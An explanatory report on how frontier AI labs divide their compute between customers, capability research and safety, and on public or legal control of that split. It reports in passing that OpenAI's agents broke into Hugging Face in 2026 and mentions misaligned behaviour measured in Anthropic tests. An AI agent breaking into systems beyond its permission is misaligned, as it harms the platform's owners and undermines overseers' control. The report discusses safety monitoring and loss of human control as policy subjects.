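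In the newest forum, held in November 2025 for Meta, Microsoft, Cohere, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash, 503 people in India and the United States discussed AI agents. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists two guiding questions, including where users see the most value in agents. The answer could help a company choose between products, and so indirectly affect how it allocates its chips.

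Almost all of these exercises were about how a finished model should behave, and none covered how a lab should allocate its compute. Three others came closer to research priorities.

In Anthropic's survey, Americans picked their top three hopes for AI, and 48% included curing diseases. When asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 44% included putting safety over growth in their top three choices. These answers don't show that the public wants labs to spend more chips on medicine and safety, because respondents didn't have to give anything up. Anthropic didn't ask whether they would accept a later cure in return for more safety research, or tighter limits on a chatbot in return for either.

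Conversations with outsiders did lead to an experiment at Anthropic. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes the company's meetings with scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In one session, participants discussed how a mentor can act as an external conscience. Anthropic then gave Claude a tool that returned a short reminder of its ethical commitments. When the company built the tool into Claude's decisions, misaligned behaviour fell markedly in several tests. Anthropic hasn't yet established how much of the improvement came from the reminder and how much from pausing. The participants were invited thinkers rather than a cross-section of the public, and Anthropic chose which idea to test.

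The third case concerns what researchers test for. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* says Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used its Global Dialogues, a series of public consultations, to shape their evaluation agendas. It doesn't say how much testing changed as a result.

### From advice to a binding decision

Ovadya and colleagues sort such exercises into six "Democracy Levels", according to how much power an organisation hands over. Their example is a set of rules on persuasion by AI, but the levels apply just as well to compute.

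| Level | What the public process does | What this could mean for compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L0 | Nothing | Executives set every share |
| L1 | Informs the decision | A panel gives advice, and executives use what they like |
| L2 | Writes a decision that takes effect unless the company amends or vetoes it by a procedure fixed beforehand | The panel sets the shares, and executives can depart from them only for listed reasons |
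| L3 | Makes a binding decision, as long as it is feasible | The shares apply for two years |
| L4 | Starts automatically when a set condition occurs, and binds | A new panel meets whenever the lab's compute doubles |
| L5 | Also governs when and how such processes happen | Public bodies decide which compute questions come next |

The Democracy Levels framework places Anthropic's 2023 experiment and Meta's forums at L1. OpenAI's 2025 exercise also meets its definition of L1, since internal reviewers decided what to adopt. Anthropic could have reached L2 by fixing in advance how it would edit, accept or reject the public's rules.

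Power and representativeness don't always go together. Meta's Oversight Board, a panel of experts and public figures, makes binding decisions about individual posts, which Ovadya and colleagues rate at L4. Meta didn't design the board to represent the public, while its forums are meant to do so but have no power.

Meta has also tried binding votes. In 2009, the company, then called Facebook, promised to follow user votes on policy changes if at least 30% of active users took part. In November 2012 it proposed ending the system, and it put the plan to a vote the next month. About 669,000 people voted, 88% of them against the plan. But Facebook had roughly a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1%, and the company went ahead. The promise was close to L3 on paper, but with so many users, hardly any vote could reach the threshold. A randomly selected panel avoids the turnout problem, because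 500 well-chosen people can represent a population better than 669,000 volunteers.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that moving to a higher level is risky if participants are poorly informed or easy to manipulate, because the organisation may bind itself to a bad decision. The organisation also needs a way to bind itself, such as a contract or a clause in its charter, which a chief executive would find harder to escape than a promise.

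### Points where the public could come in

A single vote would miss many of the choices that shape a model. Bachmann and colleagues go through the development of an AI system stage by stage and match each one to a kind of collective decision:

- **Permission to build.** Before work starts, people agree on tests that the finished system must pass. For software that screens job applicants, this could be a maximum level of bias.
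- **Training data.** People vote on the mix of sources, or on kinds of data to exclude.
- **Design.** Developers draw up a list of designs that are good enough for the task, and the public can veto those with unacceptable effects, such as very high energy use.
- **Values.** People choose a set of principles much as voters elect a committee, so that a minority can win some of the places. This would address the worry about majority rule in Anthropic's experiment.
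- **Release.** If it is unclear whether the system has passed the agreed tests, people decide that as well.

Compute budgets affect all of these stages but are not one of them. If the public sets a strict limit on bias and the lab gives hardly any chips to the people trying to meet it, the lab will probably miss the limit or ask for a looser one. Bachmann and colleagues also warn that developers can easily cite technical requirements as a reason to disregard public opinion. An executive could do the same with compute by insisting that the chips for a large run can't be split.

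They propose deciding the mix of training data by "portioning", in which people divide a whole into shares. This suggests a way to approach decisions about a lab's compute, which somebody also has to divide.

### A citizens' assembly on compute

A citizens' assembly is a randomly selected group of people who hear evidence, deliberate and make recommendations. Ireland's assembly of 99 citizens considered abortion, among other subjects, and recommended legalising it in 2017. The next year, 66% of voters backed repealing the constitutional ban. Ordinary people can evidently work through a bitter moral dispute and reach a view that the wider public shares.

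For a lab, an assembly could set ranges for broad uses of compute and leave the choice of projects to staff. It might work like this:

1. An independent organiser picks 150 people by lot, balanced by age, sex, education and region, and pays them for twelve days' work over three months.
2. The lab gives them its current split in broad categories. Its executives, safety researchers, customers and critics all give evidence and answer questions.
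3. Members discuss what they would give up for more of each use, then agree on a minimum and a maximum share for it.
4. The ranges last two years. Managers and researchers decide everything inside them.

An invented result shows how much this would leave to the lab.

| Use of compute | Minimum | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 25% | 45% |
| Making models more capable | 30% | 50% |
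| Safety research | 8% | 20% |
| Exploratory research with no planned product | 5% | 15% |
| Outside researchers and public projects | 2% | 5% |

The minimums add up to 70%, so executives could allocate the other 30% as they liked within the maximums. The organiser would have to check that the minimums never total more than 100% and the maximums never total less than 100%. In a surge in demand like the one for OpenAI's image generator in March 2025, managers could raise the customers' share to 45% that day without asking anyone. They couldn't raise it further by taking all of a research programme's chips.

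Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 would have fitted the range for customers, since paying and free users together accounted for at most 34% of the total. OpenAI's spending in 2025 wouldn't have, because roughly half of its compute went to inference. OpenAI would have had to turn customers away and use the freed chips for research, which might have made its models advance faster. Members who wanted to slow AI down could easily vote for a low ceiling on products without realising that it might speed AI up.

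The expense would be small for a large lab. Paying 150 people $300 a day for 12 days would cost $540,000. Even if organisers, travel and experts brought the total to $5 million, that would be about 0.05% of what Anthropic spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Secrecy would be less of a problem than in a staff vote, because members would need to know only how compute is broadly divided, not the details of any experiment.

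Briefing an assembly is a harder problem, because lab staff would know far more about compute than anyone else involved. The assembly would need to pick some of its own witnesses, and someone outside the company would have to check its figures.

What happens after the public is consulted matters at least as much. In 2019 the French president, Emmanuel Macron, promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate assembly "without filter". He rejected some, and his government weakened others. In early 2021 the members gave the government an average of 3.3 out of 10 for how it had handled their work. A lab that wanted to avoid this could start at L2, publish a short list of reasons for leaving a range, such as a security emergency, and explain in writing each time it did so. The lab would still have a veto, but the veto would be harder to use.

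A lab that accepted such limits alone might lose customers or researchers to a rival that didn't. Ovadya and colleagues argue that democratic processes needn't be slow, especially if companies invest in better ones. That helps with delay but not with a competitor that spends more on capability. One assembly for several labs would deal better with this competition, and the industry forum on agents suggests that companies will at least consult the public together.

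### Who should set the pace?

An assembly that only sets how a lab divides its compute can change what the lab works on without slowing it down. OpenAI's computing capacity more than tripled during 2025. If an assembly had cut the share of compute used to make models more capable from 50% to 30% over that year, the compute for that work would still have almost doubled. To slow development, an assembly would also need some power over how many chips the lab buys.

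It isn't clear that the public would use a say in labs' research priorities to slow AI down. In Anthropic's survey, only 27% of Americans put slowing development for safety among their three preferred ways to make AI benefit humanity, while 47% chose holding companies legally liable for harm. But someone can think AI is moving too fast and still prefer liability as a remedy, and Anthropic didn't ask how a lab should divide its compute.

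OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a blueprint published in June 2026, accepts that no single company should decide the pace of AI development and argues that such choices belong to democratic processes. By this it means elected representatives and federal law, not assemblies or votes by users. Under its proposals, Congress would require frontier labs to assess severe risks, publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire outside auditors every year. Federal rules would replace state laws on the same risks. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, would test the most capable models before release.

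This is democratic in the sense that Himmelreich prefers, because it works through existing institutions. But the blueprint leaves most of the decisions to the company. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it ran out of time, the company could go ahead without penalty. The proposals on compute cover America's lead over other countries and the machines CAISI needs for testing, but not how a lab should divide its own chips.

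Khan (2026) assesses the blueprint provision by provision in a critique of the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. She argues that society does not chart its own course when lawmakers merely ratify a company's proposals, and that lawmakers need the capacity to develop policies themselves. On CAISI's powers, she says that "mandatory" quietly becomes closer to "advisory". The deadline makes this worse, because the check is weakest when the agency has the most work.

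Khan also worries about who will write the tests. OpenAI wants CAISI to work with the labs on ways to measure how much AI is speeding up its own development, but there is no agreed method yet. If the companies supply the data and help design the measure, they will influence what counts as dangerous, whatever the law says. And if Congress cancels state laws before the federal tests exist, there may be neither for years. She sees a case for OpenAI's design because it avoids putting one government censor between a company and the public. But she objects that it also removes the only hard stop, and that liability can't undo a catastrophe.

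Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails safety tests. This would give elected officials more control over finished models and some indirect influence over compute. A lab that expected its model to fail would have a reason to give its safety researchers more chips before training ended, though its executives would still decide how many.

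## Can a share of compute be reserved for safety?

A lab can reserve a minimum share of its compute for safety research to protect that work from other demands on its chips. An executive can promise this minimum, a board can adopt it, and a legislature can require it. OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in 2023, and people still disagree about what the company promised.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

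In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company said in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike. Both left the company in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

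About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team's work told Fortune that it never got close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team drew its chips from the company's regular compute budget, which leaders reassessed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra "flex" compute between reviews, but senior managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team its requests had been refused, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. The team did publish experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but a source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

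OpenAI announced a reserved share of compute for Superalignment without changing how it allocated chips. The team still had to request compute like everyone else, and its success depended on who asked. Five of the sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Sam Altman and then stopped directing the team. He had been its only member with enough influence to win arguments over compute. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

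These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. A later New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz found much the same, putting the team's share at 1% to 2% of compute, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

### What the pledge was worth

Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the 20% meant, and one of Kahn's sources said nobody ever explained this to the team. It could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% at first with most of the compute coming in the final year.

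Suppose the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do C units of work in a year, and its capacity then tripled annually. OpenAI's chief financial officer reported that growth rate for 2023 to 2025 (Friar, 2026, *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*). Over four years, the company's chips could do C + 3C + 9C + 27C, or 40C, units of work.

| What "20%" might mean | Compute for safety over four years | Share of all compute |
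| --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth of the original chips, used throughout | 4 × 0.2C = 0.8C | 2% |
| A fifth of one year's work by the original chips, spread over four years | 0.2C | 0.5% |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI has each year | 0.2 × 40C = 8C | 20% |

The announcement's wording fits the top row best. On that reading, safety would get 20% of OpenAI's compute in the first year, 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. OpenAI could keep its promise and still use more than 99% of its compute for other things in the fourth year. But the Superalignment team existed only in the first year, when even this reading required 20%. If the team had 1% or 2%, OpenAI was far behind, unless other teams were doing most of the promised work or OpenAI planned to catch up later.

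The four years run until July 2027, and OpenAI's capacity has grown so much that it could catch up quickly. Running a fifth of its end-of-2023 capacity for four years takes as much electricity as running its end-of-2025 capacity for about a month. But a month of compute in 2027 wouldn't make up for research the team couldn't do in 2023, because the results would come too late for several generations of models.

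In July 2024, US senators asked OpenAI what it was doing to dedicate the promised 20% of its compute to safety research or, if it wasn't doing so, what percentage it was dedicating (*Letter to OpenAI*, published by Senator Schatz's office). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company would continue to uphold the promise over multiple years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers* (2024). He added that the commitment had always covered safety work across the company, not just one team. Altman then wrote publicly that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its compute to safety efforts "across the entire company", as quoted in Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*.

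The original announcement partly supports this defence, because OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But OpenAI pledged the compute to controlling superintelligent systems, and described that effort as additional to its existing work on the safety of models like ChatGPT. By 2024 it was counting all safety work towards the pledge. Altman also left out the words "secured to date". Taken literally, his version was a promise of ten times the compute in the top row of the table, for a much wider range of work.

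OpenAI has since disclosed some figures on the compute it uses for safety, but they don't show whether it kept the pledge. After its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, it expanded its monitoring of models for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says this monitoring takes extra compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the pledge. If inference took half of OpenAI's compute and the company monitored half of that, monitoring would need extra compute equal to 5% of the total. OpenAI didn't say how much of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

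The company also gave safety work priority when it built more secure research environments after the break-in, moving safety and alignment work into them first while many other jobs stayed paused. By November it required a safety review before a model could move from training to staff use, and another before it could move to customers, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Like the government release tests that Anthropic proposed, these reviews give developers a reason to devote compute to safety, but less reason to devote it to research that might help in five years.

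### How large a share?

Some researchers want safety to get much more than OpenAI promised. The economist Gan notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

A third of a research budget and a fifth of a lab's compute are shares of different totals. A research budget includes salaries but excludes the chips that serve customers. If a lab uses two thirds of its compute for research, a third of its research compute is 22% of the total. On the same assumption, the 6% of research compute in Anthropic's one-week snapshot was about 4% of all its compute. Anthropic would need more than five times as much to reach a third of its research compute, although "ethical use" might cover some work that its estimate left out.

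### A legal minimum that relies on publication

The most detailed proposal for a legal minimum came in August 2026, soon after the employees' letter on pacing AI. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, suggests requiring frontier labs to use at least 70% of their compute to run models for outside customers. At least 25% would go to safety research that the labs publish, or to outside safety non-profits. Labs could use the remaining 5% as they liked.

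Suppose a lab now uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety and 45% for customers. Under the full minimums, safety would get at least 25% and customers at least 70%, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The rule would therefore limit capability research as much as it would protect safety research, and AI Futures Project intends both effects.

The group wants the government to phase this in, beginning with a trial minimum of 5% to 20% of compute for safety. The strict version would start around the time AI can fully automate software engineering. The members' median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030.

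A lab might try to get around the 70% rule by serving customers who are really helping its research. For example, it could have an outside company use its models to generate training data and then take the data back. AI Futures Project would ban labs from buying AI-generated data and from training on the data their customers leave behind.

A harder problem for the 25% rule is deciding what counts as safety research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and easier to sell. The lab understands the work much better than a regulator does and has a reason to label as much of it as possible "safety". AI Futures Project proposes checking whether the lab has published the work, which is easier than judging its purpose.

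Requiring labs to publish research done with the reserved compute might help keep that compute for safety. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new training method costs $10 million of compute to develop and would let a lab win $30 million of business from its rivals. If the lab keeps the method secret, it gains $20 million. If it has to publish, its rivals can use the method too, so the lab wins no business from them and loses $10 million. It would do better to spend the reserved compute on actual safety research.

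But publication doesn't remove every incentive to do capability research. If the method instead cut the lab's own running costs by $30 million, it would still be worth developing, even if rivals saved money too. AI Futures Project seems to expect some such research, as it assumes in its projections that the published safety research advances capability as much as another 5% of the lab's compute would.

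The group would start the safety minimum at about 5%, low enough to do little harm even if labs used all of it for capability research. Labs would publish the results and the code, apart from agreed exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask outside auditors to let them withhold more, but the auditors would make sure that any capability advance was made public. Once the arrangement was producing safety progress without much capability progress, the group would raise the minimum to 25%.

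AI Futures Project wrote the proposal in about a week and acknowledges its drawbacks. A lab might not want to use its newest code in an experiment it has to publish, so safety teams could end up studying systems that differ from the ones that matter most. The group thinks a private version might work about as well, but auditors would then have to decide what counts as safety research and estimate how much it would help the lab's models. Requiring publication was meant to avoid those judgements.

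A fixed percentage also slows AI development at the wrong time. The AI Futures Project calculates that most of the extra time would come while models were still relatively weak. It would rather slow progress later, when mistakes could be worse and the models could help with safety research. A lab would also get no credit under the rule for choosing a less efficient design that is easier to inspect.

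For these reasons the group would prefer a limit on risk, if the government could run one well. Independent assessors would estimate each lab's chance of causing a catastrophe, and the government would set a maximum, such as 1% a month. Labs could choose the cheapest way to stay below it. But nobody can check such an estimate against a record of past catastrophes, and labs would press the assessors for low numbers. Reserving a percentage of chips for safety is a cruder rule, but people can measure that percentage.

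A minimum share of compute gives a safety team chips, but it doesn't guarantee good research. Superalignment had only about 25 people left when it closed, and a team that small might struggle to use a quarter of a large lab's compute well. AI agents could change this. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), from the US think tank the Institute for Progress, cites an experiment on an open safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% in a similar amount of time. If agents can run the experiments, a small safety team can use far more chips, and a shortage of chips does more harm to its work.

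### Waiting for a warning sign

The same report from the Institute for Progress proposes moving compute to safety only if a particular danger appears. The government would first identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If labs crossed a threshold, the government would give them incentives to move chips and staff away from that research. Those resources could go to serving customers and building new applications, or to research that makes automated AI research safer and helps society cope with it.

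The labs lose little from this if the danger never materialises. That matters to Fist and colleagues because more capable AI could speed up economic growth and help cure diseases. They want any policy to target only serious, irreversible harms and to avoid penalising cautious labs. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version for a newsletter, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing AI down outweigh the disadvantages, partly because governments may regulate badly.

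AI Futures Project worries that waiting is dangerous because nobody will agree the threshold has been crossed until it is too late. It wants to try out a safety minimum now so that labs and officials know how to run one. Fist and colleagues ask how long policymakers would have to act if progress stayed exponential. They would prepare by expanding CAISI, the government's AI testing body, to a budget of at least $84 million a year. They would also let it subsidise compute for labs' alignment teams, which would add to safety research without taking chips from anyone else at the lab. But even the whole $84 million would cover less than a day of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter of 2026.

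Recent events at OpenAI suggest that restricting a dangerous activity won't by itself help safety research. In August 2026 the company found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and limited where staff could run it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that over the following week, the reinforcement learning compute going to Astra-class models fell by 59%, while the amount going to other models rose by 17%. Because the other models had been using about three times as much, this replaced about 85% of the compute Astra had lost, and the total fell by only about 2%. A government that only banned the risky work could expect the same result, so to help safety research it would also have to influence where the freed compute went.

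Fist and colleagues argue that only democratically accountable political leaders have the legitimacy and power to coordinate such a shift. Their plan and AI Futures Project's are both democratic in a limited sense. Elected governments would influence the broad uses of compute, much as the citizens' assembly in the previous section would, but labs would still choose individual projects.

### Who should give up the compute?

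More compute for safety has to come from serving customers or from capability research. AI Futures Project would take all of it from capability research. Gan built a mathematical model to work out when capability research is the better source, and found that it often is not.

The model covers the period between AI that can automate software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the lab's total compute doubles every six. The lab starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers. Gan assumes that continuing with this split has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, by which he means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Three further assumptions do most of the work:

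- Capability research speeds up with the square root of the compute it gets. If the lab halves the research share, research runs at 71% of its former pace. The lab finishes 4.1 months late.
- Half of all safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because researchers also learn from models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth.
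- The value customers get grows with the square root of the compute that serves them, so they miss the first chips they lose less than the later ones.

A regulator wants to reduce the risk without delaying any capability by more than a year. In Gan's main case, customers also can't lose more than 11.5% of the value they would have received over the 18 months. Suppose the regulator moves a constant share of compute from customers to safety, up to that limit. Customers need 78% of their original compute to keep 88.5% of the value (0.885² ≈ 0.78). Their share of compute therefore falls from 45% to 35.2%, and safety's rises from 5% to 14.8%. Safety learning then runs at ½ + ½ × √(14.8/5), or 1.36 times its original speed. In the model, the chance of catastrophe falls to 57.7%.

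Using the safety compute early works better. At the beginning, the lab has fewer chips and weaker models, so reserving a given share takes less away from customers. Anything researchers learn at that point also reduces the risk at every later stage.

| Policy in Gan's model | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
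| Constant share taken from customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 57.7% |
| Two stages | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | 50% | Over a third, falling to 5% | The rest | 51% |

These percentages follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts. The comparison between policies is more useful than any single number. The 75% comes from an example that AI Futures Project gave to illustrate its risk limit. Gan also set the effectiveness of safety research so that a year's pause at the start would cut the risk to 40%, a figure adapted from the same example. He therefore assumes that safety research works well. When he assumes a 25% risk at full speed, early spending cuts it to 14%.

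Gan argues for early spending, but AI Futures Project's plan starts at 5% and rises to 25%. The two are compatible if the government finishes its trial before the dangerous period begins. If the trial runs into that period, labs will be spending least on safety when such spending is most valuable in the model.

Taking compute for safety from customers reduces their service now, while taking it from capability research delays new capabilities and gives safety researchers more time before each one arrives. In the model, a point of compute taken from capability research reduces accumulated risk 25% more than a point taken from customers, even allowing for the longer time the world spends at each risky level.

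But slower research also makes customers wait for better models. Each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the period by about three days. It also delays the release of the chips that capability research won't need after that. If all those chips can then serve customers, customers' share of compute jumps to 95%, so the delay is a large loss and taking safety compute from customers now does less harm. If none can, customers' share stays at 45%, and taking the compute from research does less harm. In the main case, the answer changes when customers' eventual share is 63.5%.

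Other assumptions can settle the question however many chips customers eventually get.

| If this is true | The cheaper source is |
| --- | --- |
| Capability research starts with more than 64% of compute | Capability research |
| Capability research starts with less than 42% | Customers |
| Extra compute barely speeds up capability research | Capability research |
| Extra compute speeds it up almost in proportion | Customers |
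| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | Capability research |
| The extra safety work may cost customers more than about 30% of their value | Capability research |

Outsiders can only roughly estimate the spending figures needed to apply this rule to a real lab. At Anthropic, at least 73% of compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than serving paying customers, which Gan says favours taking safety compute from capability research. But the 73% includes serving free users. Subtracting Tom's Hardware's estimate for them leaves about 66%, barely above the 64% line, and that still includes Anthropic's own use of Claude and its existing safety work. OpenAI used about half of its compute for research in 2025, which puts it between the two lines, where the answer depends on what happens to the chips later.

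AI Futures Project's full minimums go much further than Gan's main case. By Gan's formula, cutting capability research from 50% of compute to 5% would delay the end of the period by about 15 months, which exceeds his one-year limit. The delay would be about 10 months if published safety research advanced capability as much as AI Futures Project assumes. AI Futures Project wants the delay because it gives everyone more time to deal with the risks, while Gan treats it mainly as a loss to customers that needs to be justified.

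A regulator would have to set the shares before knowing how well safety research works. Gan finds that this matters surprisingly little. In his main case, the best fixed shares come within 0.15 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve with fixed shares. The exception is when safety work also advances capability, where a regulator who doesn't know this can fall several points short. This gives some support for publication, because it would let outsiders see how much capability progress the safety share was producing.

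### Rivals, China and political misuse

Gan's model has only one lab and treats the rival as a deadline, so it leaves out the risk that a lab limiting itself alone falls behind its competitors. A law covering every US frontier lab would remove much of that risk. If one lab has two million chips and another has 500,000, limiting capability research to 5% of each lab's chips would leave 100,000 and 25,000 for it, so the larger lab would still have a four-to-one advantage.

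However, the 70% rule would not treat all labs equally. A new lab with good researchers and few customers would have to find buyers quickly or leave chips idle. A company like Google might comply easily if the law counted the chips that serve users of its other products. Legislators would have to specify whose compute they were dividing, which is at least as hard as defining what OpenAI had "secured to date".

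Customers would get more service under the 70% rule but lose some of the benefits of better models. Labs might also find the extra service hard to sell. Gan cites an estimate that, in the short run, usage of language models rises only slightly faster than their price falls. A lab that wanted to sell twice as much would then have to cut its price roughly in half, and its revenue would hardly grow. Anthropic could first serve the customers it turns away, and demand may respond more to price over several years. But a lab can't assume that chips moved out of research will earn as much as those already serving customers.

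Competition with China is the most common reason for opposing any American limit. AI Futures Project estimates that US labs lead Chinese ones by four to eight months. It thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because Chinese companies make much of their progress by learning from American models and methods. On that estimate, the US could slow down for a while and speed up again if China got close. The group adds that US labs can't yet protect their models from foreign spies, so racing ahead might give China better models to steal.

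This argument depends heavily on the one-year estimate. If China kept improving quickly without American models to learn from, the US would have much less time. The publication rule also conflicts with the group's reasoning, since Chinese labs could read whatever American labs had to publish. AI Futures Project recognises this tension, and would make all AI research public under an international agreement but only safety research if the US acts alone.

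Officials could also use a safety rule to reward friendly companies or punish others. AI Futures Project considers this a strong reason to base the rule on compute shares rather than estimates of risk. A minimum of 25% applies to every lab, so if an official lets one lab reserve only 10%, the others can point to the number. Unfair treatment is harder to show when the rule relies on risk estimates, because the assessor can always say it was a matter of judgement.

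Even so, a compute rule would leave officials to decide when to raise the minimums, which code labs may keep secret and whether a product counts as serving outside customers. Fist and colleagues warn against creating a regulator that someone could use to concentrate power in a few companies. Congress could reduce that risk by writing the percentages, exceptions and dates into the law, but it would then have to pass another law to correct any that turned out to be wrong.

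## Could outsiders check how a lab uses its compute?

A promise to reserve compute means little if only the lab can check whether it was kept. After OpenAI made its 20% pledge, the public took about ten months to learn that the safety team had never come close to getting that share. A legal minimum would need a faster and more reliable check.

Outsiders can't check how a lab uses its compute with public evidence alone. Epoch AI estimates labs' spending from accounts and other public evidence, and some of its ranges are very wide. It estimates that the Chinese company MiniMax spent between $5 million and $51 million on compute to train its video model Hailuo 02. Nobody could enforce a 25% minimum with figures this imprecise. The lab would have to supply its records for someone else to check.

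### From a log to a published split

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how outsiders could verify that labs have moved chips out of capability research during a slowdown. The records this requires would also help anyone who wants to know how a lab divides its compute.

The lab would start by logging every job on its chips. Each entry would list the chip-hours, the chip type, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for experiments would also identify the code, the data and any AI agent that launched the job. Entries for customer use would record the model, the amount of text processed and whether the results feed into training. They would also include a transcript unless the lab has agreed not to keep that customer's data.

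Next, the lab converts its different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent of an H100. The ratio it uses can change research's measured share of compute. For example, a lab might have 100,000 older chips serving customers and 100,000 newer ones doing research. Research gets 67% of the compute if the lab counts each newer chip as two older ones, and 71% if it counts each as two and a half. Dean and Larsen therefore want labs to publish the ratios they use.

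AI systems and staff then sort the jobs by whether they help make models more capable. The lab also estimates how much compute sat idle, including spare chips, breakdowns and new racks that hadn't started work. It publishes the resulting split, perhaps every two weeks. Dean and Larsen give this example, with invented figures that don't describe any real lab:

| Use of compute | Share |
| --- | --- |
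| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

They count 66% of the compute as capability work, including the 2%, because that 2% also improves the lab's models. In a second invented split, for a lab that has slowed down, capability work falls to 20% and customers get 51%.

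Each disclosure would explain the method, the likely error and any discrepancy the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe perhaps 30 projects chosen at random from the "other research" category, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of that category's compute were really going to capability research, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time. If only a hundredth were, the chance would be about 26%, but new samples every two weeks would almost certainly include one within a year. Readers would still have to recognise from a short description that the project was capability research.

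Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

### How accurate could an audit be?

Dean and Larsen don't think this basic version is strong enough to verify a slowdown. Once a compute limit costs a lab money, its staff have a reason to put work in the wrong category or leave some compute out of the count. Executives might deceive the auditor, or staff might deceive the executives. Errors can also build up without anyone lying, because a team that wants its project to count as "other research" will tend to find arguments for doing so.

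They estimate that additional measures could let auditors limit the error to about 6%, even when a lab is under strong pressure to misreport. If that means 6% of the lab's total compute, auditors could easily tell the 66% in the first example from the 20% in the second. But a lab that reported 20% might be using 26%, nearly a third more than it admitted. Audits like these would therefore suit a loose limit much better than a tight one. For example, the full minimums proposed by the AI Futures Project would leave at most 5% for capability research, and an error of six points could more than double that.

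Auditors could also test labs' unreleased models, as AI Futures Project recommends. If a lab reports a large cut in capability research but its models keep improving at the same rate, auditors have a reason to ask why. AI Futures Project also suggests that whistleblower protections and staff interviews might be enough to verify how a lab splits its compute, if the government were willing to impose harsh penalties.

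### Where safety research ends

Entries for work that serves two purposes are the hardest to sort. Researchers who wanted AI systems to follow human wishes helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. The method also made chatbots far more useful, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. An auditor could not have accurately labelled those chip-hours as only "safety" or only "capability".

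A researcher may want to make a model safer and still produce something that makes it more capable, so the researcher's intentions don't determine whether an experiment counts as safety research. Sometimes nobody knows which effect an experiment will have until it is over.

Dean and Larsen count a job as capability research if it has any positive effect on capability, even if it also helps safety. They admit that they can't give a precise definition and that there are many edge cases. They care less about the exact line than about preventing labs from doing much to advance their models under the label of safety research.

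That is a sensible rule for verifying a slowdown, but it makes the "other research" figure a poor measure of how much a lab cares about safety. A lab whose safety team mostly does work that also improves its products might report 4%, while another might report 8% because it runs studies that nobody uses. Anyone comparing the two would need the project descriptions as well as the percentages.

### What the law already makes public

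Securities law makes companies that sell shares to the public report their finances, which is how outsiders learned what Anthropic spends on compute. But the accounts don't separate safety research from capability research, and Alphabet's don't show how many of its chips go to DeepMind.

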